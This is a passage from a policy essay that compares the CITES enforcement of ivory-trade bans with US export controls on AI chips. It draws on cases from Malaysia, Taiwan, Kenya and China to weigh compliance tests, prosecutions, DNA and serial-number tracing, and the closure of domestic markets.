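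A country can comply only on paper partly because the exit rule counts completed actions, and training courses are easier to complete than prosecutions. A government with 20 actions in its plan could finish 16 workshops and meetings, report that it was "on track" to prosecute major dealers, and meet the numerical test for leaving. Campaign groups such as the Environmental Investigation Agency have criticised the process for giving too much weight to governments' self-assessments. The Secretariat can question these ratings but has few staff to check them.

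Governments comply even less when they face no deadline or penalty. In 2013 the parties agreed to send samples from every ivory seizure of 500 kg or more for forensic testing, so that investigators could learn where the elephants had lived. By early 2016 TRAFFIC had received results for 11 of the 61 seizures covered.

Bangkok's figures are more convincing than a progress report because outsiders counted the ivory in shops anyone could enter. Outsiders have few such opportunities with chips, since they cannot walk into a Malaysian data centre and count the servers. A chip action plan would need a measure that the government being judged could not produce itself, such as chips' responses to location checks.

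### The American threat over chips

In the November 2026 rule that introduced the five-country licence requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Commerce Department would be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion". It listed the possible consequences:

- import restrictions on the country's goods
- new licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to it
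- a lower standing in the American export control system
- a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies and people, or a temporary ban on exports to them

Only the last of these would fall mainly on the smugglers. The others would also hurt honest businesses, as a CITES suspension does, and give those businesses a reason to press their government to act. But BIS announced the threat in a single sentence, without saying how it would judge whether a government tolerates evasion.

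| | CITES | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A treaty that governments chose to join | American law, and other countries' need for American technology and customers |
| Evidence | Seizure records from 98 countries and territories (2016) | American investigations and intelligence, much of it unpublished |
| Who decides | A committee of member governments | The US government |
| Chance to object | Before the committee decides | Public comments after the rule has taken effect, and diplomacy |
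| Route out | Published test | No published test |

No international body could easily supply what is missing. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate controls on goods with military uses, has not adopted the American limits on AI chips. It works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand do not belong to it.

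A foreign minister who wants to know what would satisfy Washington may have to ask several departments. BIS issued the November rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

But the American system is much faster. BIS released the rule three days before it took effect, while Singapore's ivory case lasted more than a year. CITES could give Singapore time to argue partly because ivory traffickers work more slowly than chip smugglers.

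### Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix, the local arm of Megaspeed, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry announced its check on re-exports. In between, markets reacted to the news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over an affair with a senior figure at Megaspeed. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had paused about half of financing deals for new data centres while they waited for Washington. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021.

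Malaysia's government therefore has a strong reason to protect its access to American chips. The American threat worked without being official, since bankers and shareholders reacted before BIS had published anything. But the ministry may have been responding to the scandal as much as to the expected controls.

Malaysia also has a reason to limit its cooperation. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that business was open, and its operators understood it to be legal. Thailand risked a CITES suspension that would hurt its orchid growers if it didn't close its ivory shops, which it could easily do without. Malaysia, however, could lose a large industry whether it does what Washington wants or refuses.

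Washington also has not given Malaysia a clear way to succeed. BIS put Malaysia on the high-risk list even though it requires permits to export American AI chips. The permit requirement may have achieved too little to earn an exemption, but BIS has not said so, and other governments may conclude that reform brings no reward.

The United States could make more precise demands of Malaysia. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, as AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) explains, and Speedmatrix brought in its own servers. Malaysian rules also don't make data centres disclose their users. The United States could ask Malaysia to start recording the serial numbers of imported servers and requiring data centres to report large customers to the trade ministry, both by a fixed date. It could then promise to lift the licence requirement if independent checks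 found the servers in place. This would combine a deadline, which worked in Thailand, with outside verification.

Singapore's authorities complained on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. If that is accurate, the United States was penalising Singapore for a problem it had not fully helped Singapore investigate. The two governments have since agreed to keep in touch about the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). They will also follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Those arrangements could become Singapore's way off the list.

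Sharing evidence has helped ivory investigations, though slowly. Singapore seized a tonne of ivory on its way from Uganda to Vietnam in March 2014 and passed the details to African investigators that June. Singapore says the information contributed to seven arrests in Kenya three years later.

Thailand has so far only promised closer scrutiny, and its record on ivory is a reason to give that promise little weight until it passes a law or prosecutes someone. The United States also has less leverage over Thailand than over Malaysia if data centres matter less to the Thai economy, though import restrictions would hurt Thailand because it exports heavily to the United States.

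### Taiwan's new law

Taiwan restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC, but sending AI chips to most other Chinese customers was still not a crime there in June 2026. When prosecutors made Taiwan's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May 2026, they therefore had to rely on another offence, falsifying documents, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

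In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 B300 servers allegedly reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. If the account is right, officials stopped 43 per cent of the 130 servers, which is about the rate at which smugglers would break even at April 2026 prices. But the police found this scheme, and the average for all schemes, including those never detected, must be lower.

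In October Taiwan announced that it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, with up to five years in prison for smugglers. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the change to commitments in a trade agreement under which the United States had cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwan got lower tariffs in return for a change that outsiders can check by reading its laws. It was also left off the five-country list, though not necessarily because of the law.

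The maximum fine is about $92,500, so only the prison term is likely to deter anyone. A smuggler who bought a B300 server at the American price, spent another 5 per cent on moving it and sold it at the December 2026 price of $3 million would make about $2.4 million. The fine would be less than 4 per cent of that profit.

China can also retaliate against Taiwan for helping to enforce American controls, a risk Thailand did not face when it closed its ivory shops. After the Huawei and SMIC decision, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. Some Taiwanese also want to keep control of their own policy. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argued that Taiwan should use older American listings to find gaps in its own controls, but not automatically adopt every name.

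### Why the same pressure fails on China

China had joined CITES and accepted its rules before anyone threatened it over rhino horn. It could ban the trade without giving up anything it considered vital, and present the ban as its own conservation policy. But it has never accepted the American chip controls, which exist to hold it back. Smuggled chips help the companies it wants to succeed, and reselling them is legal in China.

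Most of the penalties in the November rule would also add little, because the United States already restricts chip exports to China and has put many Chinese companies on the Entity List. Import restrictions remain possible, but China can retaliate in ways that Taiwan could not in 1994. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China limited exports of rare earths, metals and magnets that American manufacturers need.

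Washington could offer to let China buy more chips legally if Beijing acts against smugglers. Beijing seems unlikely to do much in return, since its companies are already allowed to buy H200s and it has kept most of those chips out of the mainland.

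## Enforcement capacity and investigations at the source

China will not police its own grey market, so the controls have to stop chips before they reach it, and the earliest chance to do that is at the source. Ivory comes from the range states, the countries where wild elephants live. Nearly all of them had outlawed poaching, but they had few people to enforce the law, and traffickers could afford to bribe some of them.

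### Rangers and courts

The largest site in the CITES poaching programme, around Selous and Mikumi in Tanzania, covers about 81,000 square kilometres. If each ranger patrolled 50 square kilometres, the site would need about 1,600 rangers. The 10 kg of ivory from a typical elephant earned a Kenyan poacher about $1,900 at the 2014 peak, which was several months' pay for a ranger in much of Africa. A ranger could earn a share of that money by telling poachers where the patrol was going.

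Traffickers whom rangers caught could often avoid serious punishment in court. The conservation group WildlifeDirect studied wildlife trials at 18 Kenyan courts between 2008 and 2013 and found 70 per cent of the case files missing, often because officials had sold them, according to Parsons's *Eyes in the Courtroom*. The highest fine was $500, about what a poacher earned from one elephant in 2018.

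Kenya brought in a much tougher law in 2014, and by the next year monitors could find 94 per cent of the case files. The share of defendants who pleaded guilty fell from 65 to 19 per cent, probably because people facing heavy penalties preferred to go to trial. Trials became longer, which gave defendants more time to tamper with evidence. The share of convicted people who went to jail doubled, but only from 3 to about 6 per cent.

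Kenyan prosecutors now win most of their wildlife cases, and most of those cases are small. *Profiling prosecuted wildlife crimes in Kenya* (Riungu, Sosnowski and Petrossian, 2025) covers 1,099 prosecutions from 2018 and 2019. Illegal grazing was the most common offence, and 687 cases had a single defendant. For crimes involving endangered species, the average sentence was a choice between almost five years in prison and a $340 fine. Across all offences with such a choice, 73 per cent of the fines were paid.

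Cases against exporters went much worse. *Following the Ivory* (2026), by the Nairobi court-monitoring group Seej Africa, covers 125 ivory prosecutions that the group observed between 2023 and 2025. Global Initiative's *The long road to prosecuting Moazu Kromah and his wildlife-trafficking network* follows 15 seizures with suspected links to one trafficker, nearly all of them over a tonne.

| Kenyan cases | Period | Convictions | Source |
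|---|---|---|---|
| All wildlife offences | 2018–2019 | 90% of offences decided or withdrawn | Riungu and colleagues |
| Ivory cases | 2016–2019 | 88% | Earlier study cited by Riungu and colleagues |
| Ivory cases in areas of heavy trafficking | Concluded 2023–2025 | 61% (44 of 72) | Seej Africa |
| Large shipments linked to one trafficker | 2010–2022 | 1 of 15 | Global Initiative |

The rows cover different years and courts. Some of the 15 large cases were still running in 2022, and in three nobody had been charged. But these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 90 per cent to one case in 15.

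One of the 15 began in March 2015, when a lorry carried a container that was missing one of its two seals through a gate at Mombasa port. The container held tea leaves and 3,127 kg of ivory, which Thai officials found four weeks later. Prosecutors charged nine people, and after more than eight years the court acquitted them all. Seej Africa says the prosecution presented no evidence against six of the nine and never showed the court the port's video of the lorry. Prosecutors blamed Thailand for not returning the ivory, but they had known for four years that Thailand would not return it.

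Seej Africa's monitors judged 18 of their 125 cases corrupted and 41 more doubtful. No court has confirmed those judgements, and a badly prepared case can look like a bribed one. But InsideKE's *Corruption Prevalent in Ivory Court Cases, Court Monitor Finds* (2026) describes a case in which somebody swapped the seized tusks for hippo teeth before the trial, which is harder to explain by incompetence. Officers must bring the ivory to court whenever a witness to the seizure is due to testify, which can mean more than ten trips per trial.

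### Poverty, corruption and the price of ivory

In *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty*, Hauenstein, Kshatriya and colleagues (2019) investigated what drives poaching across the continent. They analysed 18,007 carcasses that patrols had found at 53 African sites between 2002 and 2017, of which rangers had classed 8,860 as illegally killed. For each site and year, the researchers modelled the chance that a carcass had been poached, which is what PIKE measures. Their explanatory variables included rainfall, infant mortality, the number of very poor people per square kilometre, an index of perceived corruption, ratings of law enforcement, the weight of large ivory seizures and the price of ivory. The model also allowed for lasting differences between sites and countries that these variables didn't capture.

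They converted PIKE into the share of elephants that poachers kill each year:

poaching rate = PIKE × natural death rate ÷ (1 − PIKE)

If 3 per cent of elephants die naturally each year and half of all carcasses are from poaching, poachers are killing another 3 per cent. By this method, the typical site lost 10.4 per cent of its elephants to poachers in 2011 and 3.7 per cent in 2017. Herds can grow by about 5 per cent a year, so many were shrinking quickly at the 2011 peak and might have held steady by 2017.

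Poaching was worse where more people were poor, where law enforcement was weaker and where the national government was more corrupt, and it rose and fell with the price of ivory. The analysis also estimated how poaching would change if every site matched the best value on record for one variable at a time, such as Botswana's corruption score in 2012 or the ivory price of 2002. Corruption and price made the most difference. Poverty also made a difference, better law enforcement a somewhat smaller one, and the weight of ivory seized almost none.

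When fitted to data up to 2013, the model predicted about half the variation in the next four years. But the relationships are correlations, and corrupt countries may differ from clean ones in ways the model omits. The price of ivory is the same for every site in a given year, so its link with poaching rests on 16 data points, no matter how many carcasses patrols counted. The model also used the price of legal mammoth ivory in China as a substitute, because no good price series existed for smuggled tusks.

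Kuiper, Altwegg and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers and facilitators of the illegal killing of elephants*, repeated the analysis with 64 sites, data up to 2020 and 3,012 price records for raw elephant ivory. They again found that more poaching was associated with bad governance, weak law enforcement, poor households and high ivory prices. The two papers share several researchers, and the price series stopped in 2015, so the second paper is only partly independent support for the first. Midgette and Gore's doubts about the link between price and poaching are reasonable given how few years of data there are, but both analyses found a link.

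### Zakouma

Hauenstein and colleagues rated law enforcement below corruption, but rangers can still do a lot of good, as they have at Zakouma, a park in south-eastern Chad. Its herd fell from more than 4,000 elephants in 2002 to about 450 in 2010, mostly because raiders on horseback, many of them from Sudan, killed them. In 2010 Chad handed the park to African Parks, a non-profit that runs reserves for governments. The new managers kept patrols going through the rainy season, when staff used to leave, and put satellite collars on elephants so that rangers could stay close to the herds. They also built airstrips and gave villages radios to report strangers. Raiders killed six rangers in 2012, but African Parks counted only about two dozen poached elephants over roughly the next eight years. By 2018 the herd had grown to more than 550.

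A shortage of elephants probably doesn't explain the drop in poaching, because losses also fell as a share of the herd. The herd shrank by about 24 per cent a year before 2010, whereas two dozen deaths in eight years, out of about 500 animals, is less than 1 per cent a year.

The objection that the raiders went elsewhere is harder to answer. In early 2012 horsemen killed at least 300 elephants in Bouba N'Djida, a park in northern Cameroon, and in March 2013 poachers killed almost 90 in one night in south-western Chad. The raiders might have attacked those herds anyway, since the herds were less well guarded and Zakouma had few elephants left. Nobody can say how many elephants Zakouma's rangers saved across the region.

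Displacement may also cause the association between law enforcement and PIKE to exaggerate what more rangers everywhere would achieve. Suppose two parks each lose 10 elephants a year to poachers. One hires more rangers, and its poachers then kill 2 elephants there and 8 in the other park. The parks now lose 2 and 18 elephants, which makes the rangers look very effective, but the total is still 20.

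### Relatives in different containers

An investigation that removes the exporter avoids some of this problem, because a poacher who moves to another park still needs somebody to buy the tusks. Samuel Wasser, a biologist at the University of Washington, has spent two decades using DNA from seized ivory to find those buyers. His method has four steps:

1. Scientists sort the tusks in a seizure into pairs by the width of the base, the colour and the mark left by the gum, and take a sample from only one tusk of each pair.
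2. They freeze the sample in liquid nitrogen, grind it up and extract the DNA.
3. They compare it with a map of elephant genetics made mostly from dung, which shows where the animal lived, often to within about 300 km.
4. They compare it with DNA from every other seizure they have tested.

In the fourth step, the team originally looked for two tusks from the same elephant. Many tusks had no partner in their own shipment. The team found 26 of the missing partners in other shipments, which linked 11 of 38 large seizures, according to the University of Washington (2018). The linked shipments had left through the same port, nearly always within ten months of each other.

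Such matches are rare because scientists can't afford to test every tusk. They tested about a third of each seizure on average, so even when both of an elephant's tusks were seized, they had about a one in nine chance of testing both. In 2022 Wasser and colleagues published a way to match tusks from parents, offspring, siblings and half-siblings as well. If other seizures contain six tusks from a tested elephant's close relatives, and scientists test a third of the tusks there, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (2/3)^6, or 91 per cent.

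The researchers applied the DNA method to 4,320 tusks from 49 seizures, which totalled 111 tonnes and dated from 2002 to 2019 (University of Washington, 2022). They found more than 600 matches between related elephants, almost 40 of them involving the big Singapore seizure of 2019 (Vartan, 2022). They could link most of the seizures. Wasser told Dunham (2022) that as few as three criminal organisations, and probably fewer than six, exported most of the large shipments.

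A DNA match shows that two elephants were related, and investigators have to infer from this that their tusks had the same exporter. Female elephants stay with their families for life and most males stay nearby, so relatives tend to die in the same area, often in the same raid. If their tusks turn up in two containers, the same people probably collected them. But two rival exporters could have bought from the same poachers, so the team checked the genetic links against phone records, number plates, shipping documents and bank records, according to FOX 13 News' *Elephant tusk DNA helps crack down on poaching*.

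Chance matches are a smaller worry. Testing 4,320 tusks allows up to 9.3 million comparisons, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce only about nine false links, compared with more than 600 found. A bigger limitation is that scientists can test only the tusks officials seize, so an exporter who never lost a shipment would not appear in the data. For the same reason, the known links are probably an undercount, according to an article in The Conversation.

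### Why networks matter more than seizures

Moazu Kromah, a Liberian who ran his business from Kampala, shows how little seizures alone can achieve. Officials seized more than 30 tonnes of ivory between 2011 and 2016 in the 15 cases on Global Initiative's list, and Kromah was still trading at the end of that period. An exporter can absorb losses like those at the break-even rates for ivory.

When Kenyan prosecutors brought charges at all, they usually charged minor figures, such as shipping agents and transporters, over a single seizure. In 2016 a Kenyan court sentenced Feisal Mohamed Ali to 20 years in prison for dealing in 314 pieces of ivory, according to Indakwa in *Ivory trafficking case exposes gaps in Africa's wildlife law enforcement*. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because of irregularities in the evidence. The trial covered only one seizure, although DNA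 had linked that ivory to 24 others. When a case depends on one seizure, a single bribed witness or missing exhibit can end it. A corrupt official would find it much harder to spoil evidence held in several countries about 25 seizures.

Ugandan officials first arrested Kromah in 2017. He offered them a large bribe, and police who searched his house found Interpol documents about his case. After the Ugandan prosecution stalled, American investigators had an informant buy three rhino horns from his group, which gave them a case they could bring in New York. He pleaded guilty there in 2022, and the court sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

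The Kromah case shows that investigators could get a major exporter prosecuted once they moved the case to a court that his money could not influence. It does not prove that arresting exporters reduces poaching. Poaching had been falling since 2011, long before Kromah's first arrest, so his removal can't explain most of the decline.

### The source of AI chips

Chip controls have an advantage that range states lacked, because Nvidia, TSMC and a few server makers handle the chips before anyone can smuggle them. The United States and Taiwan are also rich countries with working courts. Of the factors associated with poaching, the chip trade shares high prices but not local poverty. Weak enforcement and corruption take different forms in the chip trade, where the enforcement agency is understaffed and corruption occurs mostly inside companies.

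Congress appropriated $191 million for BIS for 2025. The reported budget of $122 million for that year apparently leaves out some of the agency's work. Congress raised the appropriation to $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties, partly because its technology is outdated. The request would buy about 820 B300 servers at the American price. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers moved chips worth many times $450 million in 2025.

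BIS has stationed only about a dozen export control officers abroad and completes somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year. That is more than 80 checks per officer, on top of their other work, so staff from embassies and the United States do many of them. The checks cover every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Doubling the number of checks would help, but inspectors would still have to choose which buyers to visit, and that choice depends on what sellers report.

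Funding also takes time to improve enforcement. BIS has to recruit agents who understand both servers and shell companies, and good agents can earn more advising the companies BIS regulates. A new officer in Singapore can start visiting warehouses within weeks, but a complicated investigation may take years. The Applied Materials case, discussed below, concerned shipments from 2021 and 2022 and ended in 2026.

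### The Keelung indictment

Just as traffickers in Kenya needed port officials to let containers through, exporters of AI servers need somebody at the manufacturer to approve the sale. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought a case over 130 B300 servers that centres on one such person, a manager at Nvidia. AP and Stan (2026) report nine defendants in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, while Focus Taiwan (2026) reports eight in *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China*.

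Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" because he was responsible for authorising the release of the B300 chips. They want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. They allege that some defendants built fake websites and falsified information, and that some set up a company in Japan that helped move eight of the servers. The charges remain unproved, and AP does not report that the manager took a bribe. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. Supermicro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

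According to the prosecutors, company staff must visit a customer who buys more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese company moved exactly eight, so a single order for all of them would not have required a visit, though AP does not say how the orders were divided. Banks have the same problem with people who split cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold. Nvidia and the server makers could add up orders by owner, address and source of payment, and visit when the total passes eight, but this would not help if the person adding up the orders were part of the scheme.

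An insider would be expensive to replace, but smugglers could bribe one with a small share of their profit. At the April 2026 price, a smuggler made about $420,000 on each B300 server that reached China, or $3.4 million on eight, and a tenth of that is more than most managers earn in a year. By December 2026 sellers in China were asking about $3 million a server, and at that price a tenth of the profit on eight would be about $1.9 million. The controls help to raise prices in China, and higher prices let smugglers afford larger bribes.

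Companies can make each bribe less useful. If two people in different offices must approve a sale, and neither knows in advance who the other will be, a smuggler has to corrupt more people. Companies could also look for names that recur in smuggling cases. In Kenya, a senior customs official's name came up in evidence about two ivory shipments, though he said one of the documents was a forgery. Honest staff who approve many orders will appear in some of these cases by chance, so a recurring name should lead only to an investigation.

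### Fines on companies

The US government has fined some large companies heavily for breaking export controls. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million. It had sold about $45 million of products through a front organisation to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea without licences. The fine was twice the value of the machines, the most that BIS could impose.

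A simple sum shows how far such a fine can deter. Suppose a company makes a profit of m on each dollar of illegal sales, and BIS catches a share p of them and fines the company twice their value. The company loses money on average if

p > m ÷ 2

For the maximum fine to outweigh the expected profit from illegal sales, BIS would have to catch more than a quarter of them at a profit margin of 50 per cent. At 75 per cent, close to Nvidia's gross margin, it would have to catch more than three-eighths. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light, so the maximum fine would barely deter a company that cared only about expected profit. A criminal conviction, legal costs and the loss of government customers add to the penalty.

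This calculation makes smuggling look more profitable than it is for Nvidia. Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so a server it refuses to a suspicious buyer goes to a lawful one at about the same price. The company gains almost nothing from the illegal sale and risks a great deal. Applied Materials, by contrast, may have had no other buyer for a machine it could not sell to SMIC. In Nvidia's case, individual employees and small distributors that can charge smugglers a premium have more reason to smuggle than the company does. A fine on the company works mainly by giving its managers a reason to watch them.

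Nvidia's new compliance post could change incentives if its holder can stop a sale without the sales department's agreement and their pay does not depend on revenue. If they can only advise, a manager under pressure to meet a target will probably overrule them. A company can also use a compliance office to show that it took care while keeping bad news from senior staff. BIS forbids that kind of deliberate ignorance, but it can act only if it finds out.

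### Rewards for informers

A corrupt manager's colleagues are the most likely to notice the corruption. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner in 2025, would have BIS pay informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects because of their information. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million, much more than most smugglers could offer for silence.

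The reward would do less against shell companies set up for smuggling, because the informer's share comes from the fine and a company with no assets will never pay a large one. BIS could solve this by paying informers a share of the value of the goods it recovers. The 56 servers that never left Taiwan were worth about $31 million at the American price, so a 10% reward would be about $3.1 million. Such a reward would also make smugglers trust one another less, since any member of a group could collect it by reporting the others.

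Kenya's wildlife service pays informers for each arrest, and Seej Africa's monitors think this encourages informers to tempt people into crimes, sometimes together with corrupt officers. In August 2024 a magistrate ruled that officers had entrapped two women, the first such finding in a Kenyan wildlife judgment, according to InsideKE. BIS would avoid much of this problem by paying only after a conviction, a fine or the recovery of the goods. The proposal would also need to protect informers in Taiwan or Malaysia, where American law can't stop an employer from sacking them.

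### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose letting BIS accredit private auditors, who could inspect data centres and check whether exporters had investigated their customers properly. No such system exists yet. Exporters would pay for the audits, so the number of checks could grow without more funding from Congress.

An auditor who depends on an exporter for work has a reason to overlook violations. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their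 pollution.

BIS could copy this design by having exporters pay into a fund and choosing the auditors itself. Servers, unlike factory chimneys, can be moved overnight, so auditors would need to arrive with little warning. They would also need to test machines rather than read labels. A smuggler with millions to gain can offer an auditor a larger bribe than a polluting factory would, which makes the repeat checks essential.

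### Linking chip seizures

Chips carry better evidence of their history than tusks do. DNA can place an elephant within a few hundred kilometres, whereas a genuine serial number can lead to a particular sale. Investigators could link chip cases in four steps:

1. Record the serial number of every smuggled chip that officials seize or find for sale, and read the identity stored inside it where they can switch it on.
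2. Ask the manufacturer who bought the chip, who approved the order and who paid.
3. Search other cases for the same buyers, bank accounts, freight companies, addresses and approvers.
4. Find the rest of each suspicious order and ask the buyer to show where it is.

The fourth step is to look for other servers from the same batch, much as wildlife investigators look for an elephant's relatives. Servers from regular channels reportedly come in batches of at least 128, so a single server found in Shenzhen could lead to at least 127 others. If the buyer can't produce them, investigators have evidence of a much larger crime.

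Copied serial numbers would mislead a search that relied only on labels, but they can also help investigators connect cases. If the same number appears on one machine in Malaysia and another in Shenzhen, at least one label is false, and both machines probably passed through people who knew each other. Payments are useful too, because a smuggler can peel off a label but still has to pay the supplier. A bank account that paid for servers in two cases is stronger evidence of a link than a shared shipping company, which may have thousands of honest customers.

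Chip smuggling may be as concentrated as the ivory trade was, since two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. But large schemes attract more attention, and Wasser's team studied only large ivory shipments, so both sets of evidence could miss many small smugglers. The broker with two servers in his luggage, for example, would leave few links for investigators to find. If investigators broke up a network, high prices would attract replacements, but a newcomer would still need an approved buyer or an insider, and those are much scarcer than people willing to carry a server.

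The obstacle is that nobody holds all the records. Nvidia has records of its direct sales, server makers have records of theirs, banks have records of the payments, and prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore each have part of the evidence. Wasser's laboratory could compare seizures because governments sent it samples, though most governments did not send samples from most large seizures. A chip database would need a similar central organization to hold it, and rules that let companies share customer records without revealing them to competitors.

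Investigators could start with Keelung by examining the 56 servers that stayed in Taiwan and their order records, which should list the people who bought, paid for and approved them. The same names may appear on orders for the 74 servers that allegedly reached China. Nvidia's location software covers the B300 generation of chips first, so with the serial numbers of those 74 servers, Nvidia would also know which replies to look for.

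## Closing the domestic market

A smuggled server, like a smuggled tusk, earns nothing until somebody buys it. For most of the history of the ivory ban, customers could buy openly. CITES regulates only trade across borders, so shops in China kept selling carvings under government licence until the end of 2017.

A legal domestic market attracts customers who would not knowingly buy from a criminal, and it makes illegal sellers harder to convict. If the law allows some ivory, police who suspect a shop must prove that a particular carving was smuggled, whereas under a full ban they only have to show that it is ivory.

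Legal buyers may also pay more than illegal ones. China still allows a domestic trade in pangolin scales from verified government stocks. According to Midgette and Gore, the best price estimates, which are old, are $450 to $650 a kilogram on illegal markets in Vietnam and China and $1,400 on China's regulated market. At those prices, anyone who slipped smuggled scales into the legal supply would have gained at least $750 a kilogram. China has shrunk the legal market for scales gradually, cutting the official quota from 26.6 tonnes in 2015 to 1 tonne in 2025, whereas it closed its ivory market in a single year.

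### Ivory prices before and after China's closure

In December 2016 China's cabinet announced that it would end the commercial carving and sale of ivory. It closed 67 licensed factories and shops by the end of March 2017 and the remaining 105 by the end of the year. Owners could still keep their ivory or give it away, but could sell only antiques, and only at supervised auctions.

The price of raw ivory in China collapsed before the government closed the market. Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin, who surveyed Chinese ivory shops for Save the Elephants, found that traders paid about $2,100 for a kilogram of raw tusk in early 2014, $1,100 in late 2015 and $730 in February 2017. Nearly three-quarters of the fall had happened by late 2015, about a year before China announced the ban, and all of it happened before the first closures.

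Ivory prices may have fallen because dealers expected a ban and sold early. In May 2015 a Chinese official promised an eventual end to ivory carving and sales, and that September Presidents Xi and Obama pledged to act against their domestic markets. With only one price from early 2014 and one from late 2015, we can't tell whether the fall began before or after those promises.

Chinese buyers also had other reasons to spend less. An anti-corruption drive that began in late 2012 made officials wary of expensive gifts such as carved ivory. Economic growth slowed from 7.8 per cent in 2013 to 6.7 per cent in 2016. Macau's casinos, which depend on customers from the mainland and faced no new ban, lost about a third of their revenue in 2015. Gamblers and ivory collectors are different people, but the slump in Macau suggests much of the fall in ivory prices would have happened without any ivory policy.

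The wholesale price of ivory then rose by half between 2017 and 2020, according to the series that Midgette and Gore use. If the closure had worked only by deterring buyers, the price should have kept falling. The rise fits better with sellers facing more risk, or with former customers of the licensed shops turning to illegal ones. Midgette and Gore suggest that the buyers who remained may have accepted a larger risk premium in the price. They also think the closure may have coincided with shrinking demand.

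### What buyers told pollsters

WWF and TRAFFIC commissioned GlobeScan to survey about 2,000 people in 15 Chinese cities each year. The share who said they had bought ivory in the past twelve months fell from 31 per cent in 2017, before the final closures, to 14 per cent in 2018. That drop is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

Underreporting might explain some of the fall, because buying ivory was illegal in 2018. To explain all of it, though, more than half of the buyers would have had to hide their purchases. The 2017 survey also came after the announcement, so it missed anyone who had already stopped buying.

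The reported rates of ivory buying are harder to believe than the trend. If the 15 cities have 100 million adults, and 31 per cent of them bought just 10 grams of ivory each in one year, they bought 310 tonnes, about three times the UN's estimate of the world's illegal supply. Many respondents must have mistaken bone or plastic for ivory, misremembered the date, or overstated their purchases. People who answer online polls may also shop more than most.

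Shop counts are firmer evidence, but they cover only what dealers display. Vigne and Martin visited about 130 licensed shops and found that they had been reducing their displays and cutting prices before the closure. After the closure, TRAFFIC's investigators still found ivory in antique markets that had never had licences.

### Where the buyers went

Chinese buyers could also shop for ivory abroad. In Vietnam, Vigne and Martin found more than six times as many ivory items on sale in 2015 as surveyors had counted in 2008, and most of the buyers came from mainland China. The fast-growing market in Laos got the country into trouble with CITES. In Mong La, a town in Myanmar on the Chinese border, the number of new ivory items on display grew by about 60 per cent in three years, according to Vigne and Martin's 2018 report.

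The Vietnamese and Laotian surveys came before China's closure, so the ban can't have caused the growth they recorded, although campaigners and sceptics both cite these markets as proof that a closure moves trade across the border. Cheap ivory, growing tourism and weak policing were enough to cause it. The closure probably did add customers to these markets, since GlobeScan's later surveys found that people who often travelled abroad were among the keenest remaining buyers. Nobody has counted the same shops just before and just after 2017, so the number of added customers is unknown.

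Dealers also moved online. In March 2018 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu joined an international group of technology companies that promised to cut wildlife trafficking on their platforms by 80 per cent by 2020. A company can search public listings for ivory fairly easily, but it has more trouble detecting a dealer who sends photographs to a private chat group and ships the carvings by courier. Public advertisements therefore fall by more than sales do.

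### Other countries' closures

In 2016 the CITES parties urged all countries to close any domestic ivory market that contributed to poaching or illegal trade. Several governments followed China in closing their markets, most of them more slowly.

| Place | Decision | Closure complete | Notice | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | December 2016 | December 2017 | 1 year | Antiques at supervised auctions |
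| Hong Kong | January 2018 | December 2021 | Nearly 4 years | Antiques from before July 1925 |
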